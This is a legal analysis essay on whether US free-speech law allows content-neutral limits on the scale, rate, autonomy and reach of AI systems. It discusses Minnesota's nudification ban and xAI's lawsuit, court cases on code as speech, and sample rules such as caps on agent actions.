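# Regulating the Scale, Rate, Autonomy and Reach of AI Systems Instead of Their Speech

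## What it means to regulate how an AI system acts and not what it says

A government can regulate what an artificial intelligence system produces or how it operates. One law might forbid a chatbot from making certain text or images, such as sexual pictures of real people. Another might cap the number of payments, messages or deletions an AI system may carry out each second. Officials can enforce the cap by counting the system's actions, whereas enforcing the ban requires them to examine what the system produced.

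In the United States, whether a law regulates what an AI system does or what it says can determine whether courts uphold it. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are much stricter with content-based rules than with content-neutral ones. A rule is content-based if it applies, or if the government justifies it, because of the subject or message of speech. Otherwise it is content-neutral. Some AI safety proposals therefore don't restrict words or pictures, but would limit how large a deployed system is, how fast it acts, how much it does without a human, and how far it extends. Their supporters expect courts to treat these limits as content-neutral and uphold them.

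### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota passed a rule about outputs in 2026, and the lawsuit over it shows the legal problems such a rule can face. The statute, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, an app or other software. The owner must not let users "nudify" an image or video, or do it for them. To nudify is to alter or generate a picture so that it shows an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show. The result must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that individual. Tools that demand substantial human skill are exempt. Each unlawful access, download or use can cost the owner up to $500,000, and the person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual damages. According to the Free Speech Center, other laws against sexual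 deepfakes typically penalise the people who make the pictures, whereas Minnesota's penalises whoever owns or controls the tool.

Before voting on Minnesota's AI nudification ban, legislators had heard testimony about Grok, a tool from Elon Musk's company xAI that let users of a social media site edit images and post them with one click. Researchers estimated that about 65% of the images made in the first 11 days, or some 3 million, were photorealistic and sexualised, and that about 23,000 of these showed children. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), 197 lawmakers voted for the ban and one voted against it.

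xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It called the statute a content-based ban on speech and listed what the legislature had left out: any requirement that the subject did not consent, that the company knew, or that anyone shared the picture, and any exception for art, medicine or politics. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), passed on an example from the legal commentator Kathryn Tewson. If she uploaded a photograph of herself in a sundress and asked Grok to put her in a bikini, Grok would break the law by doing it.

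The state's lawyers replied, in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), that the ban regulates conduct, specifically whether a technical tool may have a certain feature. They argued that xAI does not speak when it offers Grok to the public, and that the ban is content-neutral. That label is an awkward fit, because nobody can tell whether a tool has nudified a photograph without looking at what the result depicts. The argument is not hopeless, though. The Harvard law professor Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, would also classify a ban on deepfakes as content-neutral, because the trigger is how someone made the picture and not the picture's message. He admits that the question is not entirely straightforward.

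No court has yet answered the question in this case. On 4 September 2026 the district judge, Donovan Frank, refused to block the law while the suit goes on. He did not decide the First Amendment question, according to the summary in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). He held that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, and he then also refused to freeze the law during the appeal, as Miller (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, put the law on hold on 2 October, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The US Justice Department had by then filed in support of xAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

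The ban is not in force, and the appeal continues. A court that pauses a law during an appeal normally considers who is likely to win, so the order may suggest that the judges doubt the statute. But it was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is weak evidence of that. The appeal may also depend on what state of mind the Constitution requires. Minnesota imposes strict liability, so a company can owe the penalty without having known or intended anything, and Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, thinks the Eighth Circuit may settle that question.

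### Weights, outputs and agents

An AI model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by repeatedly adjusting the weights until it does well on a large number of examples. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and enough hardware can run one copy of the model or fifty thousand at once. Deploying a model means putting it to use, and the person or company that runs the deployed system is its operator.

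An output is whatever the model produces in response to an input, such as text, an image, code, or a command to another system. Commands make agents possible. Suppose a firm has an agent pay its suppliers. The model receives an invoice as input and produces a line of text with an account number and an amount. The bank's software executes that line and returns a confirmation, which becomes the model's next input. This repeats until no invoices are left. Each payment is an outside action, a step that changes something beyond the agent's own working space. Outside actions also include messaging a customer and deleting a file on someone else's server, but not writing notes that the agent addresses to itself.

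Everything an agent does begins as an output, and nothing inside the system separates acting from speaking. Whether a rule regulates action or speech depends on what the rule looks at. A ban on nudified images applies because of what an output depicts, while a cap on payments applies because of how many the agent makes. Emails are the hard case, because an email is an outside action and, at least when a person stands behind it, also speech. A cap on outside actions holds back some emails even though no official reads them. This is the main reason free-speech law might apply to such a cap, although lawyers dispute whether AI outputs count as speech and, if they do, whose.

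### Three levels of review

American courts first decide how strictly to review a challenged law. The most lenient standard, rational-basis review, applies to ordinary regulation that burdens no speech or other fundamental right. Under this standard, the law stands if it has some rational connection to a legitimate aim, and challengers nearly always lose.

Strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, applies to most content-based rules. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. If a milder measure would work at least as well, courts strike the law down. Even Minnesota's lawyers, who argued that the state's ban would pass, conceded that a law survives this test only in "the rare case".

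Content-neutral rules that burden speech get intermediate scrutiny. The usual statement of it comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. O’Brien*, a case of 1968. David O'Brien had burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War, and prosecutors charged him under a law against knowingly destroying the cards. He said that the burning was speech. The Court replied that where speech and conduct mix in one act, the government may regulate the conduct, and limit the speech incidentally, if four things are true:

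1. The rule is within the government's constitutional power.
2. It furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to the suppression of free expression.
4. The incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to further the interest.

O'Brien lost by seven votes to one. Congress has the power to raise armies, and the majority accepted that a smoothly working draft system was an important interest, as the Free Speech Center's *United States v. O'Brien* explains. The law's aim also had nothing to do with protest, since a man who burned his card alone in his kitchen committed the same offence.

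Courts now apply the fourth element less strictly than its wording suggests. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), a dispute over the volume of concerts in Central Park, the Supreme Court held that the government need not choose the least restrictive means, as long as its rule does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Rules on the time, place and manner of speech must also leave people ample other ways to communicate.

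The outcome of the Minnesota case may depend on which level of scrutiny the court applies. xAI pointed to narrower laws already in force, including Minnesota's deepfake statute and the federal Take It Down Act. Under strict scrutiny, that argument could defeat the ban unless the state proved that those laws work less well. Under intermediate scrutiny, the existence of a narrower law would not by itself invalidate the ban. If the state is right that offering an image tool is not speech, rational-basis review applies and the narrower laws hardly matter.

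### Scale, rate, autonomy and reach

Four variables describe how an AI system operates without any mention of what it says.

Scale is the size of a system or of its deployment. Legislators can measure it by training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP) or by the number of running copies, users or revenue. A system can rank high on one measure and low on another, as when a model trained with little compute has many users. Rate is the number of actions a system takes on the outside world per unit of time. Autonomy is how much a system may do without a human deciding or approving. Reach covers who may use a system, which other systems it may interact with, and how widely its outputs spread.

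Four invented rules, one for each variable, make the question concrete:

1. The copies threshold (scale): anyone running more than 10,000 copies of an agent at once takes on extra duties.
2. The rate cap (rate): one operator's agents together may take at most 10 outside actions a second, after a burst of 100.
3. The approval rule (autonomy): a human must approve any payment above $10,000 and any deletion of another party's data.
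4. The launch cap (reach): an operator may offer a new model to at most one million users in its first 30 days.

The rate cap includes a burst allowance for short rushes of work. Over any stretch of *t* seconds, an operator's agents may take at most 100 + 10*t* outside actions, which comes to 700 in a minute and 36,100 in an hour. An operator with 20,000 copies that each act once an hour crosses the copies threshold but stays well within the rate cap, because the copies together take fewer than six actions a second. A single runaway agent that sends 50 messages a second is far below the copies threshold but breaks the rate cap after two and a half seconds, once it has used up the burst.

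None of the four rules would achieve what Minnesota's ban does. If 3 million sexualised pictures were 65% of what Grok's users made in those 11 days, the total was about 4.6 million, or just under five a second on average. Even if every picture counted as an outside action, that is only half the rate the cap allows. The approval rule covers payments and deletions, and the copies threshold adds duties but doesn't stop anything. The launch cap might have limited the editing feature to a million people at first, if the regulator had treated a new feature as a new model. When the harm comes from what a picture shows, rules that ignore content will mostly fail to prevent it. The case for such rules has to rest on other harms, those caused by speed, numbers or the lack of a person to stop the system.

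### The argument in premises

The legal case for a rule like the rate cap has four premises:

1. The rule is content-neutral.
2. Content-neutral rules get intermediate scrutiny.
3. This rule passes intermediate scrutiny.
4. A regulator can enforce it.

If all four are true, a legislature may adopt the rule and can expect it to have some effect. The fourth is a practical condition, but it also matters legally, because a rule that nobody can enforce does little to further an important interest.

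A rule that only counts things is probably neutral in its wording, but the reason for the rule also matters. Suppose a legislature adopted the launch cap because it feared what a new model would tell voters before an election. The text would still limit only the number of users, but the justification would refer to speech, and a challenger would quote the sponsors' statements in court.

It is settled doctrine that content-neutral rules get intermediate scrutiny if they burden speech, but people disagree about whether these rules do. Those who deny that an agent's commands are speech would apply rational-basis review to most of the sample rules, which would pass easily. Those who regard code and outputs as protected speech may argue that intermediate scrutiny is too lenient for some of the rules. For example, they may see the launch cap, which keeps a model from most of its potential users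 for a month, as a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens.

A neutral rule faces a milder test in court but can still fail it, and most disputes would be over whether a given rule passes. Sunstein imagines a law that lets people use AI only between 9:00 and 9:15 in the evening, or only in gas stations. Such a law would be perfectly neutral, but he expects courts to strike it down. The sample rules are more sensible, but each contains a number that the government would have to defend. It would have to justify a limit of 10 actions a second, for example, when an airline rebooking passengers after a storm may need hundreds. A government that cannot connect its number to a real harm will have difficulty showing that the rule does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

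Enforcement depends more on facts than on law. Whoever enforces a limit has to decide whether an email to 500 people counts as one action or 500, and needs access to the operator's systems to count either way. An operator could also divide its agents among ten subsidiaries and claim an allowance for each.

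## Whether code, model weights and AI outputs count as speech

A law faces free-speech review only if it burdens something the First Amendment covers. Covered activity is protected only if the law fails that review. In United States v. O'Brien, the Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment covered burning a draft card, but it still upheld O'Brien's conviction.

The First Amendment might cover four things in the case of the agent that pays a firm's suppliers. The first two are the source code, which programmers wrote, and the model weights, which training produced. The third is output that a person reads, such as the agent's explanation when the finance director asks why a bill has doubled. The fourth is the command the agent issues to pay the bill, which only the bank's software reads. American courts have been considering whether source code is speech since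 the 1990s but have hardly addressed the other three.

### Source code

Source code is a program written in a language that people can read and write. Other software must translate it into object code, which is meant for machines, before a computer can run it. Lawyers often trace the slogan "code is speech" to three rulings from around 2000. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) reviewed all three for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, and found less agreement among them than the slogan implies.

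In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a professor challenged export rules that required him to get a government licence before publishing the source code of his encryption algorithm. A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled that the requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority held that source code is expressive when cryptographers use it to state ideas exactly, test them and check one another's work. It took no position on object code, because nobody had shown that people used it to express anything. The dissenting judge called encryption source code a building tool whose ultimate purpose is to encrypt messages. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and then dropped the rehearing as moot, so *Bernstein* binds no court, although lawyers still cite it.

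Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, went further than the Ninth. It held that the First Amendment covers all source code, even if a particular program isn't used to express anything, because programmers can exchange ideas in code. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They considered what the code does only after deciding that the First Amendment applied, and treated it as a reason to use intermediate scrutiny. They sent the case back to the lower court without saying whether the export rules would pass.

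In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, considered who or what receives a communication when deciding whether it is protected speech. A company sold software that generated buy and sell signals for currency futures, and it urged customers to obey every signal. The federal regulator said the company had to register as a trading adviser, and the company argued that the signals were protected speech. The court rejected that argument because customers who obeyed mechanically were only passing instructions along, without using their own judgment.

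*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) built on that ruling. Eric Corley had posted source and object code that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs, and a federal copyright law banned trafficking in such tools. The Second Circuit sorted a programmer's communications by audience. Commands to a computer are never speech in the constitutional sense, messages to a program's user sometimes are, and code shown to another programmer presumptively is. The court treated object code like source code in this last category because a trained person can get information from either. But Corley lost, as the court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, which covered his program only because it could unlock DVDs.

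### Gun-printing files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, distributes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing a gun or gun part to anyone in the state who is not registered or licensed as a manufacturer. The company sued, arguing that all computer code is speech.

The Third Circuit rejected that argument on 12 February 2026. Krause agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that it does not cover purely functional code, which has no expressive purpose or use. She thought the comparison with sheet music failed because playing or composing music is always expressive, whereas a program can carry out a task without expressing anything. She also held that code is not covered merely because it can communicate something. Borrowing an example from the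 law professor Orin Kerr, she noted that robbing a bank is an effective way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a right to rob a bank.

Courts in the Third Circuit must now consider, in each case, what kind of code is involved, how people use it, who is communicating with whom (or with what), what the code is for, and what, if anything, it communicates. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint listed types of file without explaining what they do or express, and because the company had turned down a chance to add those details. The court therefore did not decide that gun-printing files fall outside the First Amendment. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protection, since it confirmed that some code qualifies.

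The company asked the Supreme Court in August to take the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), its lawyers, Blackman and Flores, argue that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about when a court should consider what code does. In the Sixth, the First Amendment covers any code that communicates, and the code's function matters only when the court weighs the government's reasons. In the Third, a court can end the case at the start because of the code's function. Edwards reported in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (2026) that the Court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October. A single justice can prompt such a request, so it is only a slight sign that the Court will hear the case.

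### Weights

California came close to regulating the release of weights with SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The version the state senate passed required developers of the largest models either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extreme dangers, such as help with making biological weapons capable of mass casualties, or to take precautions against such uses. A developer that publishes its weights can't impose precautions on anyone who downloads them, so the bill would have prevented some open releases. Critics cited *Bernstein* and called this censorship of code.

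Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, published before the veto, argued that weights are almost never any human's expression. The Supreme Court treats conduct as communication only if someone means to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. Weights seem to fail both tests, because a training process sets them and leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power even to begin interpreting one medium-sized model.

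This argument is strong against a firm that copies weights onto its own servers to run a product, but weaker against a research group that publishes weights for others to study. Lawfare has published the argument that machine code in general is not well understood as human expression, but *Corley* treated object code as speech between programmers, even though few people can read it. Researchers do analyze published weights and learn from them. Under Krause's test, a court would have to ask who released the weights, to whom and why.

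Developers may also borrow an argument from the gun case, in which Defense Distributed's complaint describes its files as "mere information stores" that do nothing by themselves. Weights also do nothing until a program loads them. A blueprint does nothing by itself either, but an engineer can read it. A developer would still have to show what a person learns from a list of billions of numbers.

Even if a court held that the First Amendment covers AI models, that might not help the developer much. SB 1047 restricted the release of models because of what they could do, and *Corley* upheld a restriction of that kind even on code that people can read. The Lawfare article makes this argument as a fallback, but concedes that some versions of the bill would fail even intermediate scrutiny, for instance if officials rejected safety certificates without reading them or deliberately set standards that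 no developer could meet.

### Answers that people read

When a government restricts what chatbots may say, it is not always obvious whose speech it has restricted. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what her city should do about her street, which keeps flooding. The chatbot answers that the city should buy the houses and let the street turn into a marsh, because the planned flood wall will not hold. The city then forbids chatbots to criticise the wall. The criticism is not clearly the developer's speech or the woman's, because nobody at the company had heard of the street and she had never thought of giving it up.

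Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that an AI system's answer is nobody's speech. On his account, the model has no constitutional rights. The developer built a system that can express nearly anything, including opinions its staff would reject, so the answer is no more the developer's speech than a child's remarks are her parents'. The user wanted something she did not already think, and asking a question does not make the reply her own speech. Companies have speech rights only through the people in them, so the developer has no separate claim as a company.

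Salib would still give the answer some protection, because the woman has an interest in hearing it and might use it as a tool when she writes to the council. He would have courts protect listening and tools for speech, but under tests that are easier for the government to meet than those for speech itself. Lawfare's contributors take a similar view and agree that courts should strike down a law that forbids AI systems to criticise the government. Such a law can fail even intermediate scrutiny. A ban on criticising the flood wall, for example, fails O'Brien's requirement that the government's interest be unrelated to suppressing expression.

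Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, would give the chatbot's answer about the marsh no protection, because they would not count it as the developer's speech. They argue that a person speaks only if he knows what he said when he said it. Someone who writes an ordinary program dictates its rules and can be certain of what it will produce. A machine learning system works out its own rules from examples and calculates probabilities, so its developers can't be certain. Austin and Levy are writing mainly about social media platforms. A platform that uses machine learning to remove hate speech will inevitably publish some of it, without knowing when or where. If the woman read the chatbot's answer aloud at a council meeting, though, she would know exactly what she was saying, and the First Amendment would protect her.

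Austin and Levy's test has trouble with people who pass on words they have not read. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made a bookseller liable for an obscene book whether or not he knew what was in it. Such a rule would have led him to stock fewer books, and the public would have lost access to lawful ones. Austin and Levy could reply that the books' writers knew what they had written, while nobody wrote the chatbot's answer. That reply works only if speech must originate with a human author.

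In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, denies that it does. He starts from the reader's right to receive information, citing *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). That case concerned a federal law that let the Post Office withhold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. The Supreme Court struck the law down because it burdened the addressee's rights. Barthold argues that if Americans may read a Chinese state magazine, they may read what a language model produces.

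He adds that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data, set a model's objectives and decide what it should refuse. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court had treated the editorial judgments behind social media feeds as expressive, though only on the evidence it had so far. This argument is weaker for the marsh answer, since the developer made no choice about that street. But the developer may have trained the model to discuss politics frankly, and the city's ban would override that choice.

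Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson had also argued for protection in a short 2023 essay. Salib cites them for the view that outputs are often their creators' speech, but the three put more weight on users' rights to hear an answer and to speak with its help. On their account, the woman's own rights are enough to protect the marsh answer, even if it has no author.

A federal trial judge in Florida was among the first to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The mother of a teenager who had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot sued the company that ran it. The judge rejected the defendants' request to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds, writing that they had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. Barthold thinks this defies both law and logic. The parties later settled,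 leaving only an early ruling by one trial judge, which other courts do not have to follow.

Salib and Barthold both accept that listeners have rights, but disagree about how strong those rights are. *Lamont* supports Barthold's position, because the Court protected a reader without asking whether the foreign publisher had any rights. But the law in *Lamont* singled out communist propaganda, so the case offers little guidance on content-neutral rules. The dispute matters less for those rules, because courts normally apply only intermediate scrutiny to them even when they restrict fully protected speech. Salib needs outputs to have a lower status because he thinks effective safety laws will have to limit what AI systems say, so a legislature that limits only the number of actions they take has less need of his theory.

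### Commands to other systems

When the paying agent orders a transfer of $4,200, the bank's software executes the order and nobody learns anything from it. Under *Corley*, such an order falls outside the First Amendment altogether. This is true even if a person merely clicks to let it through, because the Second Circuit held that a momentary human step does not change the function of code. Barthold's main argument does not apply to the order, because a bank's server has no right to receive information.

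A challenger might reply that a payment order is information, and quote *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions to certain buyers. The Court wrote that creating and disseminating information is speech. Taken literally, that would make every instruction sent over a network speech. Krause reads *Sorrell* more narrowly. She notes that the remark was not part of the holding. The Court assumed that the records were a mere commodity, and objected that Vermont wanted to suppress marketing messages that conflicted with its own goals. She compares code to aeronautical charts, which convey information but which courts treat as products, like a compass.

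The more serious objection is that a state could escape review by labelling speech as conduct. Colorado tried this with a law that stopped licensed counsellors from attempting to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, while letting them offer acceptance and support. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, challenged it. Two lower courts held that the law regulated professional conduct and applied rational-basis review. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court disagreed, 8–1. It held that a court must ask whether a law regulates speech in the case before it, whatever the state calls the activity and no matter how much conduct the law covers in other cases. Because Colorado let counsellors express some views and forbade others, the lower courts should have reviewed the law far more strictly.

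NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, already applies *Chiles* to disputes over online speech. xAI could use it against Minnesota's argument that the nudification ban regulates a technical feature, but the court would still have to decide whether xAI speaks when Grok alters a picture.

Under *Chiles*, a legislature also cannot turn speech into conduct by defining it as an "outside action". Suppose the director of a charity writes a letter against a new dam and has her agent email it to 5,000 voters. The letter is still her speech. If each email counts as one action, the rate cap delays the last of them by a little over eight minutes, and a court would have to decide whether that delay is justified. The same cap regulates no speech when it slows payments to suppliers. *Chiles* does not subject the cap to strict scrutiny, because the Supreme Court faulted Colorado for choosing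 between viewpoints and left room for laws that restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its content.

Some payments and deletions do express something. The Supreme Court has treated limits on political giving and spending as burdens on speech since *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), so a $20,000 donation to a campaign committee is expression as well as a transfer of money. The approval rule would place only a trivial burden on that expression, because the donor can approve the payment herself.

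Deletions raise a harder problem when a social media company's agent removes users' posts. The agent is deleting other people's data, but *Moody* suggests that the choice of what to remove can be the company's own expression. The approval rule would require a human decision for each removal, a heavy burden for a platform that removes thousands of posts an hour. Austin and Levy would deny protection to automatic removals, since a platform that relies on machine learning does not know which posts it is taking down.

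### Which of the sample rules need free-speech review

Austin and Levy argue that the First Amendment does not cover the outputs of machine learning. Salib and Lawfare's contributors would protect them mainly for the sake of listeners and people who use AI as a tool. Barthold, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson would protect most outputs that people read. These positions differ on when a court must apply more than rational-basis review to the four sample rules.

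| Rule | Outputs fall outside the First Amendment | Only listeners and tools for speech count | Outputs that people read are protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies threshold | No, unless the added duties restrict human speech | If the duties make it harder to get answers or to use AI for writing | If the duties burden copies that talk to people |
| Rate cap | For messages that a person wrote or read before sending | For messages to people | For messages to people |
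| Approval rule | For political donations | For political donations and probably the removal of posts | For political donations and the removal of posts |
| Launch cap | Probably not | Yes, under a lenient test | Yes, possibly as a prior restraint |

The camps disagree most about the launch cap, because it denies many people both answers and a writing tool for a month. It would also stop developers from publishing a new model's weights during that month, because a developer cannot limit a model that anyone can download to a million users. A research group could challenge the cap by arguing that its weights are a communication to other researchers, even if a court agreed with Austin and Levy about outputs.

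Whether the copies threshold raises a speech issue depends almost entirely on the duties attached to it. Requiring an operator to keep a working off switch burdens no one's speech, but requiring it to publish a statement about the risks of AI would compel speech, and courts would review that requirement under any of the three positions.

Legislators could avoid almost all free-speech review of the rate cap by limiting it to payments, deletions and other commands that only software reads. But the cap would then not restrict an agent that sends strangers 50 messages a second.

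## What makes a rule content-neutral

A rate cap that covers messages to people will face free-speech review, and how strict that review is depends on whether the cap is content-neutral. Judges first look at a rule's wording. If it singles out a topic or a message, the rule is content-based, even if the legislature had good reasons for it. If the wording is neutral, judges then examine the legislature's reasons.

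### Limits on loudness

In the 1940s, Trenton, New Jersey, banned from its streets any vehicle with a sound amplifier that gave out "loud and raucous" noise. A city court convicted Charles Kovacs, who had used a loudspeaker truck to comment on a labour dispute. In *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Stanley Reed's plurality opinion held that a city may protect people from noise they cannot escape. The ban applied whatever the driver was talking about, but such a rule can still hurt some groups more than others. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that newspapers and radio stations belong to people with money, while a sound truck is cheap.

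Seven months earlier, in *Saia v. New York* (1948), the Court had struck down Lockport's loudspeaker rule, which required permission from the chief of police but set no standards for giving it. The chief could therefore allow the speakers he liked and silence the rest. A rate cap would have the same defect if a regulator could waive it for any operator it considered deserving.

In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court considered a New York rule that required performers at an open-air stage in Central Park to use the city's sound equipment and technician. The city adopted the rule after complaints about concerts there, including one where it cut the power because the organisers ignored requests to turn the volume down. Rock Against Racism argued that whoever runs the mixing desk decides how the music sounds, and that the sound is part of the expression. The Court held, 6–3,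 that the rule was neutral because the city wanted to control noise and provide decent sound, and did not object to anyone's message. It added that a rule stays neutral even if it incidentally affects some speakers more than others. A volume limit, for example, restricts a rock band more than a string quartet. By the same reasoning, a rate cap would be neutral even though it slows marketing firms and never affects novelists.

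Loudness also affects how many people hear a speaker. The law review article *Amplified Speech* treats audience size as a property of speech that is separate from its content and that courts have handled inconsistently.

### Rules that officials apply by reading

After *Ward*, some courts upheld rules that named particular topics as long as the government's motives were innocent. The Supreme Court ended that in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). Gilbert, Arizona, let people put up certain outdoor signs without a permit but set different limits for each kind. An ideological sign could be up to 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely, while a sign directing people to an event could be only six square feet and go up no more than 12 hours beforehand. Clyde Reed was the pastor of a small church that met in schools and other borrowed places. Its members put up signs on Saturdays to direct people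 to the Sunday service, and the town cited the church for displaying them too long.

All nine justices ruled for the church. Clarence Thomas, writing for six of them, held that the limits depended entirely on what a sign said, so strict scrutiny applied even though the town had nothing against churches. He added that a rule can be content-based when it defines speech by its function or purpose. Gilbert failed the test because it could not show that directional signs were uglier or more dangerous than ideological ones. Elena Kagan agreed with the result but warned that the reasoning would endanger many sensible sign rules, such as those that let a homeowner mark a hidden driveway.

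The Court limited *Reed* in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising of Austin* (2022). Austin allowed signs to use digital screens only if they were about things on the same site. A billboard company that wanted to digitise its signs sued. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that the rule was content-based because an official had to read a sign to know whether the restriction applied.

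The Supreme Court reversed. Sonia Sotomayor, writing for five justices, called the Fifth Circuit's reading of *Reed* too extreme. Under Austin's rule, a bakery could display its name on a digital sign on its own roof, but not on the same sign two streets away. Officials read signs only to compare them with their location, and the rule favored no topic. Sotomayor also warned that a government cannot escape *Reed* by replacing an obvious distinction by topic with one based on "function or purpose" that achieves the same result.

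Thomas dissented, arguing that Austin's rule distinguishes between messages. In his example, Austin would let a Catholic bookshop put up a sign telling people to buy more books, but would treat a sign in the same spot reading "Visit the Holy Land" as off-site advertising.

A regulator enforcing the rate cap might have to open an email to see how many people it went to. Under *City of Austin*, that would not make the cap content-based, as long as the regulator ignores what the email is about.

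### How an exemption can undo neutrality

In 1991 Congress banned most automated calls to mobile phones, whatever they were about. In 2015 it added an exception for calls to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. A group of political consultants who wanted to make automated calls to voters then challenged the whole ban in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020).

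Brett Kavanaugh wrote the leading opinion. The exception allowed automated calls asking people to repay government loans, but calls asking the same people to donate to a campaign remained illegal, so the law favoured one topic. The government argued that the exception depended on what the caller was doing, which was collecting a debt. Kavanaugh answered that callers collect debts by talking about them. The government conceded that the exception could not pass strict scrutiny, and six justices found that it violated the First Amendment.

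The consultants still could not make their calls, because seven justices voted to strike out the 2015 exception and keep the 1991 ban. An operator that challenged a rate cap because of an exemption could get the same result, since the court might delete the exemption and apply the cap to everyone. The court's decision would depend partly on whether the legislature would have wanted the cap without the exemption.

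A rule can have exemptions and still be content-neutral. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that kept people off the pavement near abortion clinics but exempted the clinics' employees, emergency workers and anyone passing through. The Court held that the law was neutral because a person could break it by standing in the zone without saying a word. It rejected the argument by opponents of abortion that the exemptions favoured the other side. The exemptions depended on people's reason for being there, unlike Congress's exemption for calls, which depended on the calls' subject. The Court still struck down the Massachusetts law because it burdened more speech than necessary.

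### Virginia's one-hour limit

Like a rate cap, Virginia's Senate Bill 854 limits an amount. It required social media platforms to use commercially reasonable methods to find out which users were under 16, and to limit each of them to one hour a day per service unless a parent changed the limit. Platforms risked a $7,500 penalty for each violation they did not correct within 30 days of a warning. The state legislature passed the bill unanimously, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

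NetChoice sued, and on 27 February Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles blocked enforcement against its members. Her opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *NetChoice v. Jones* (2026), focuses on how the legislature defined a social media platform. The definition excluded interactive gaming and services that offer only email or direct messages. It also excluded services that consist mainly of news, sports, entertainment, e-commerce or material the provider selects, if any chat or comments are incidental to that material.

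Virginia's attorney general at the time defended the limit as a reasonable "time, place, and manner" restriction. He argued that children could look at anything they liked during the hour, and that the exemption for provider-selected material was based on the material's form, because the exemption covered every subject.

Giles disagreed. The legislature had named topics, as the town of Gilbert had, and an hour of free access did not change which topics were exempt from the limit afterwards. It had also favoured providers over users. Courts treat a preference for certain speakers as content-based if it reflects a preference about content, and the state's lawyers had suggested that this one did by arguing in their brief that hours of *Bluey*, a children's cartoon, do less harm than hours of Instagram.

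Giles therefore applied strict scrutiny. NetChoice accepted that the state has an interest in protecting children, and Giles found that interest compelling. But she held that the law was probably not the least restrictive way to serve it. Adults would have to prove their age to use the platforms. A child could not watch a church service on YouTube for more than an hour, but could watch a religious programme of the same length on a streaming service. Parents could restrict phones themselves, and the state could advertise the controls platforms already offer. The state's lawyers replied that parents were not using those controls. Giles answered that the issue was whether milder measures existed, not whether the law would work. Her answer is incomplete, because a milder measure must also serve the state's purpose, and nobody had shown that an advertising campaign would change what parents do.

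Giles thought the law would probably also fail intermediate scrutiny. It burdened too much speech, for the reasons she had already given. It also did not cover gaming, even though Virginia wanted to prevent addiction and the World Health Organization recognises a gaming disorder.

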